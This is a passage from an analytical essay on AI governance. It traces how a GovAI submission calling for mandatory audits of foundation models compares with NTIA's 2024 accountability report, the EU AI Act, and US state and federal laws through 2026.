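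In their view, a mandate could weaken this system. Companies would put the regulator's checklist ahead of their users, small firms would struggle with the cost, and large ones might shape the rules to keep competitors out. Even where a market had failed, they wanted government to show that its remedy would work.

The GovAI researchers also doubted that audits would give consistent answers. In one study they cited, 73 research teams analysed the same data on whether immigration reduces support for social policies, and their results ranged from large negative effects to large positive ones. Conflicting audits would be a particular problem if government had the power to stop models, because officials would have to decide which audit to believe.

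The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) had "strong apprehensions" about any compulsory third-party audit. It thought there were too few practitioners and too little standardisation, and preferred NIST's voluntary framework. It also wrote that audits and assessments can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, which might push start-ups to merge or stay out of the market, but it gave no source for the figure.

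Cost is a strong objection to the GovAI researchers' audit requirement because the requirement would cover even modest foundation models. The objection is weak for frontier developers, which already spend heavily on training. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. Applying the requirement only to models above a threshold would solve most of the problem. The Foundation for American Innovation's *NTIA comment on AI accountability policy* proposed something similar, reserving outside safety audits and licensing for the most powerful systems.

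Chilson and Rinehart make several concessions that weaken their own argument about markets. They accept that markets can fail when a product harms people who did not buy it, or when the seller knows much more than the customer. If criminals use an AI model to attack a hospital, the hospital may not be the developer's customer, so it cannot punish the developer by taking its business elsewhere. They also note that developers may not fully understand how their models reach certain results, and competition can do little about a danger that neither the seller nor the buyer has discovered.

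Liability law can compensate some victims after they are harmed and give companies a reason to be careful. Whether this is enough depends mostly on how bad the worst harms could be. Lawsuits and concern for reputation may be enough if the harms are like those from ordinary faulty software. But if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, suing the developer afterwards is a poor substitute for testing the model first. Even the U.S. Chamber of Commerce described financial regulation, in which supervisors examine firms and correct risks before customers are harmed, as an approach that ensures careful use of new technology.

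This reply justifies some compulsory assessment of the most capable models, but not every rule that might follow. Anderljung and colleagues shared several of the critics' worries. They warned that rules could become fixed too early, that industry could capture a regulator that lacked expertise, and that regulation can entrench large companies. By March 2024, NTIA's head, Alan Davidson, was saying government should require independent audits of the highest-risk systems, according to Roll Call's *US agency calls for audits of AI systems to ensure accountability* (2024).

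### Europe's two kinds of risk

The European Union went furthest towards what the GovAI researchers wanted. They had objected that its draft AI Act based risk levels only on how a system is used. Such a rule places strict requirements on a recruitment tool because hiring is a sensitive use, but may place few on a far more capable general chatbot. Shevlane and colleagues pointed out that a model with sufficiently dangerous capabilities could be risky even in a seemingly harmless setting. Thornton and colleagues added that rules based on capabilities and alignment would give companies a reason to make their systems safer.

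The criticism was fair to the European Commission's original 2021 draft of the AI Act but was already going out of date. Schuett and colleagues had noted in May 2023 that the Act would probably contain rules for developers of foundation models. The European Parliament adopted a version with such rules on 14 June, two days after the submission.

The final Act, passed in 2024, kept the categories based on use and added separate duties for developers of general-purpose models. All of these developers must document their models, with some exemptions for open-source ones. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", a status the Act presumes when training has used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Commission can also designate other models, taking into account their capabilities and number of users. The GovAI researchers had asked for both of these factors and a third, alignment,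 which is not among the listed criteria.

Under the EU AI Act, a developer of a model with systemic risk must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing. It must also reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. It must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the computing threshold or the developer learns that it will. The Act itself does not require an independent audit in every case, and the developer does not need a licence.

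These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained its enforcement powers a year later. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher ("The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...", The Next Web, August 2026). This is close to the power to stop developers that the submission describes, at least for deployment. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so it is less clear how far the Commission could intervene in training.

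### American law in late 2026

U.S. states have gone further than Congress, though mostly by requiring disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. They normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. Violations can cost up to $1 million each, but the law does not require an outside audit or let officials block a release.

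New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. The bill the legislature originally passed would have barred developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban. In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which contained a similar rule and would also have required annual outside audits.

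Congress has not required licenses for frontier models or given the government a general power to stop them. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report safety test results to the government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, although an executive order cannot by itself repeal them.

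The federal bill closest to the submission is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would require developers of advanced systems to take part in an Energy Department testing programme before deployment or face fines of at least $1 million a day. A year later, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the much more sweeping Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development (Reason, "Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...", November 2026). Neither bill has become law.

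## How was the submission received, and what did NTIA recommend in March 2024?

NTIA published its conclusions on 27 March 2024, nine months after Thornton and colleagues submitted their response. The agency agreed with them that government should help build independent auditing of AI, and cited their paper in at least six footnotes. It was more cautious than they were about making audits compulsory. Its eight recommendations include neither a power to pause the training of a harmful model nor minimum security standards for developers.

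### The accountability chain

*Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024) describes accountability as a chain from information to evaluation to consequences. Ellen Goodman, a law professor, was the principal author and wrote the report for NTIA with the agency's staff. Developers supply information through documentation, public disclosures and access for outsiders. Evaluators use it to audit a system or to attack it to find faults. Courts, regulators and customers can then act on their findings.

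Suppose a hiring tool turns down disabled applicants who could do the job. If its maker discloses how it built the tool and lets an auditor test it, the auditor can find the fault. A rejected applicant can then sue, a regulator can investigate, and employers can stop buying the tool. Without the disclosure, the applicant may never learn that software rejected her. Even after an audit, the maker can ignore the findings if it faces no lawsuit, investigation or lost sales.

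Goodman had good evidence that the supply of information was poor. Meta's documentation for its language model LLaMA listed the sources of the training data, including 67% from a filtered web crawl and 4.5% from the code-sharing site GitHub. For LLaMA 2, Meta disclosed only that it had used a new mix of publicly available data and none from its own products. OpenAI declined to describe how it had built GPT-4's dataset. By contrast, the BigScience research project published a detailed account of the data behind its model BLOOMZ. A reader comparing these documents cannot easily tell whether a gap reflects the nature of the model or an executive's decision to withhold information. That difficulty is a better argument for standard datasheets than the one Thornton and colleagues gave, which was only that openness about data would be very useful to auditors.

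Goodman said much less about consequences. She put most questions of liability outside the report's scope and listed some for others to answer, such as whether an auditor should be liable for a faulty audit. The GovAI researchers had also concentrated on information and evaluation.

### Eight recommendations

The agency's online summary, NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Report* (2024), divides the recommendations into guidance, support and regulatory requirements. All are for the federal government to carry out:

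- Under guidance, agencies would help write guidelines for audits and auditors, improve standard disclosures such as "nutrition labels" for AI, and advise on how liability rules apply to AI.
- Under support, they would pay for people, datasets, computing power and tools that give evaluators access to AI systems. They would also fund research on testing and on tracing AI-generated content.
- Under regulatory requirements, they would require some independent evaluations, strengthen the government's capacity to deal with risks that cross sectors, and make federal contractors and grantees follow sound AI practices.

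The contracting recommendation was probably the easiest to carry out, because the government can set conditions for its own suppliers without regulating everyone else. NTIA hoped practices adopted for federal contracts would spread to the rest of the economy.

### How much would NTIA require?

NTIA recommended that agencies require independent evaluations and inspections "as needed", and only for "high-risk AI model classes and systems". It said that systems posing a high risk to people's rights or safety should "in some circumstances" be required to undergo independent evaluation, certification or both. For some models and systems, this should happen before release and continue afterwards. Agencies could use their existing powers or might need new ones.

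These qualifications leave nearly every difficult decision to others. An agency could accept the recommendation in full and still require nothing, by concluding that a particular frontier model needed no evaluation. Thornton and colleagues had wanted every foundation model developer to undergo audits, which was too broad, but a developer could have told whether the rule applied to it.

Goodman was cautious because there were too few auditors and too few settled methods to audit every high-risk system, so some requirements might have to start later. She also expected mandatory audits to make the profession grow faster, much as the GovAI researchers expected early audits to help develop the science. The two points are compatible if government announces a requirement now and gives auditors and developers a few years to prepare. NTIA mentioned delayed implementation but proposed no date.

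The agency also differed from the GovAI researchers on what makes a system risky. It wanted risk assessments to depend on where and how people use a system, the approach the researchers had criticised in Europe's draft AI Act. Goodman thought it was difficult to call a system high-risk without considering a particular use. She liked a draft White House memorandum that listed uses of AI presumed to affect rights or safety, with exemptions depending on context.

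The disagreement was narrower than it looks, however. Goodman accepted that obligations could also increase with a system's capabilities, and the phrase "model classes" leaves room for rules about foundation models. She wanted a federal body with expertise across sectors partly because of these models. A bank regulator can examine a bank's use of a chatbot, but the model behind it may also be used to give medical advice and write software, and no existing regulator was responsible for all these uses.

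NTIA went further than the submission on licensing. It recommended compulsory certification for some high-risk systems, though it wanted more thought given to which of them should need it before release. Goodman describes compulsory certification before release as a form of licensing. She also reports that some commenters strongly supported licensing high-risk foundation models, or at least reviewing them closely. She does not cite Thornton and colleagues there, which is further evidence that readers at the time did not see their paper as a licensing proposal.

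She also reports opposition to licensing. Engine, which lobbies for start-ups, warned that licensing could become a "regulatory moat" protecting companies already in the market. Imbue, then called Generally Intelligent, thought other policies could achieve the same goals without making it so hard for small companies to build AI.

Medical device regulation includes an option between licensing and unrestricted release. Most of the riskiest devices need approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before sale, while makers of most medium-risk devices submit a notification for the FDA to review. Most low-risk devices are exempt. Goodman thought notification might suit AI systems of limited risk, but warned that it could slow development. For frontier models, notification would address a weakness in the stopping power the GovAI researchers proposed, because officials would at least know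 that a release was coming.

### Where NTIA cited the submission

Goodman cites the paper as the "GovAI Comment" in notes 98, 159, 160, 216, 242 and 249. In note 98, on datasheets, she lists it with four other comments. In notes 159 and 160, on access, she credits it with the idea of a tiered research API and uses its point that structured transparency can reconcile access with security.

On the deepest kind of access, she relied on the Alignment Research Center, which had tested GPT-4. The Center argued that auditors should be able to do whatever a criminal could do after stealing the model. Auditors can check their access against that standard, which makes it more useful to them than the GovAI researchers' general call for "sufficient" access.

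In note 216, Goodman quotes the researchers' observation that few people could audit the most advanced models. Note 249 concerns their request for research on structured transparency. They had proposed it mainly to protect secrets and privacy, but she included it among ways to make compulsory audits cheaper, since an auditor who can ask specific questions doesn't need to obtain and handle all of a company's data.

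Goodman writes that some commenters wanted compulsory audits of foundation models, which was the GovAI researchers' most important proposal, and in note 242 she cites only their submission for that view. She doesn't endorse the proposal, and moves straight on to objections about missing standards and the cost to small businesses. She is also cool about the dangers that most worried the researchers, putting "dangerous capabilities" in quotation marks and referring elsewhere to "alleged catastrophic risks".

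Goodman writes that some models should not go into use until outsiders have evaluated them. Her footnote cites the draft White House memorandum, the Alignment Research Center and SaferAI, a French nonprofit, but not Thornton and colleagues, who had called evaluation before release the most important stage. SaferAI had recommended risk assessments before deployment, tests for dangerous capabilities, third-party model audits, restrictions on use, and red-teaming. The abstract of the expert survey that Schuett and colleagues had published a month before the deadline lists the same five practices in the same order. SaferAI very likely took them from there, so the GovAI researchers' work seems to have reached Goodman's footnote through SaferAI's comment.

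In the NTIA report, Goodman directly cites other papers by the GovAI researchers. She cites the paper on auditing language models that Schuett wrote with Mökander and others when discussing the need for evaluators and companies to work together. She cites the paper by Shevlane and colleagues, including Anderljung, at least three times, including in notes on a minimum period for testing frontier models before release and on the shortage of auditors.

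### The two sets of recommendations compared

| The submission: government should... | NTIA's nearest counterpart | Result |
|---|---|---|
| support standards for foundation models | Support American and international work on AI standards | Matched |
| support a research API linked to the National AI Research Resource | Fund the resource and tools for access, without specifying an API | Partly matched |
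| fund structured transparency tools | Fund research on access tools that protect privacy and security | Matched |
| ensure that auditors are independent | Write guidelines and certification standards for auditors, who would disclose their criteria for independence | Matched |
| build regulatory capacity through information-sharing by frontier developers | Build capacity across sectors, with registries and incident reports | Partly matched |
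| require audits of foundation models and their developers | Require independent evaluation of high-risk models and systems as needed | Partly matched |
| ensure that assessments inform release decisions | Require evaluation before release for some models and systems | Partly matched |
| be able to block a release or pause training | Require certification in some circumstances; nothing on pausing training | Partly matched |
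| require minimum cybersecurity standards | None | Absent |

The three full matches, which involve money, standards and the rules for auditors, are all things that Thornton and colleagues wanted government to do "immediately". None of the four things on their "soon" list, which would have forced developers to act, has a full match.

The missing cybersecurity standard is the most surprising difference. Goodman discusses cybersecurity at some length, but mostly as a source of ideas for AI accountability, such as paying people who find flaws. NTIA may have thought the issue was already being dealt with, because President Biden's October 2023 executive order required developers of the largest models to report how they protected the models' weights. But reporting weak protections does not strengthen them, so the researchers' proposed standard would still have added something.

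### Did the submission change NTIA's mind?

The agreement between the two documents is weak evidence of influence, because many other commenters asked for the same things. Google DeepMind recommended datasheets and, like Microsoft, supported the National AI Research Resource. The Alignment Research Center and a group of researchers called the AI Policy and Governance Working Group wanted better access for auditors. The AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of trade unions, wanted compulsory audits. Goodman cites Google DeepMind's comment in at least 15 notes, more than twice as many as cite the GovAI paper in the same parts of the report.

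Both documents also drew on the same research. They cite *Outsider Oversight* by Raji and colleagues on the design of audits, and NTIA had cited the paper by Mökander, Schuett and others before it received any comments. By the time NTIA finished its report, the executive order had settled some of the questions the researchers had advised on.

The submission's influence is better judged by whether NTIA adopted its distinctive proposals. NTIA's recommendations do not include rival audits of the same company, regular records of computing power, or a power to pause training. The research API is the strongest candidate for a proposal that NTIA took from the submission. Goodman cites only the GovAI paper for the version with different levels of trust, and she suggests that the National AI Research Resource could help evaluators get access to AI systems. But this idea was already in circulation,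 since Heim and Anderljung had sent a paper to the government task force on the resource in 2022. It is reasonable to conclude that NTIA's staff read the submission closely and found it useful, but not that the report would have been very different without it.

### Reactions to NTIA's report

Supporters of stronger oversight, such as Serena Oduro of Data & Society, mostly welcomed the report as a basis for further action.

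The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that is generally sceptical of new technology regulation, criticised NTIA for favouring auditors and lawyers over the adoption of AI. The criticism is partly fair, because several recommendations would create work for both professions, and NTIA did not estimate what compulsory evaluations would cost or compare that cost with the harm they might prevent. In its own comment, the think tank had argued that regulators should focus on the companies that use AI, because they make the most important decisions about its effects. Goodman cites this argument but thought developers should be accountable too, since they know things about their models that their customers do not.

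NTIA would reply that people adopt technology more readily when they have good reason to trust it. Goodman quotes Rumman Chowdhury, an AI auditor, who told Congress that "brakes help you drive faster". She also points to Energy Star, a voluntary American label for efficient appliances, with about 1,700 participating manufacturers. The analogy works well for a buyer who wants to know whether an AI product does what its maker claims, but less well for harm to strangers. A household that buys an efficient refrigerator gets a smaller electricity bill, while a company that buys a safer model may get nothing in return.

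### What became of the recommendations

NTIA's plans depended heavily on Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023. The order told NIST to develop guidelines for testing AI and told the National Science Foundation to start a pilot of the National AI Research Resource. Goodman called the report's recommendations a natural continuation of the order. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The report was never legally binding, but after the revocation agencies no longer had instructions from the White House to do much of what it recommended.

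NTIA praised the US AI Safety Institute, which was created within NIST in February 2024, as an important step towards reliable tests. In June 2025, the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and directed it to focus on national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, also called for more evaluation of AI. It proposed that the renamed centre examine frontier models for national security risks, and that NIST remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework. The focus on national security risks brought federal policy closer to the GovAI researchers, who had prioritised tests for dangerous capabilities, than to NTIA, which had begun with mortgages, hiring and deepfakes. But the plan did not propose the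 compulsory independent audits that the researchers had considered necessary.

The federal government kept stricter rules for its own use of AI. The White House budget office issued its final memorandum on agencies' use of AI the day after NTIA's report. In April 2025, the Trump administration replaced it with one that still required agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it and to assess its likely effects, and gave them until April 2026 to put these practices in place. The requirements cover a benefits office that uses AI to decide claims, for example, but they place no general duty on the company that trained the model.

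The National AI Research Resource has also outlasted the order that started its pilot. The pilot opened in January 2024 and gives researchers computing power, data and some access to commercial models. The *Action Plan* supported a permanent version, and in 2025 the National Science Foundation invited proposals for a centre to run it. This helps academics who could not otherwise afford such work, but it falls short of the research API that Thornton and colleagues wanted for auditors.

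NTIA's own role in AI policy changed the most. The December 2025 executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws also gave NTIA 90 days to set conditions that would deny some federal broadband money to states whose AI laws the Commerce Department considered "onerous".
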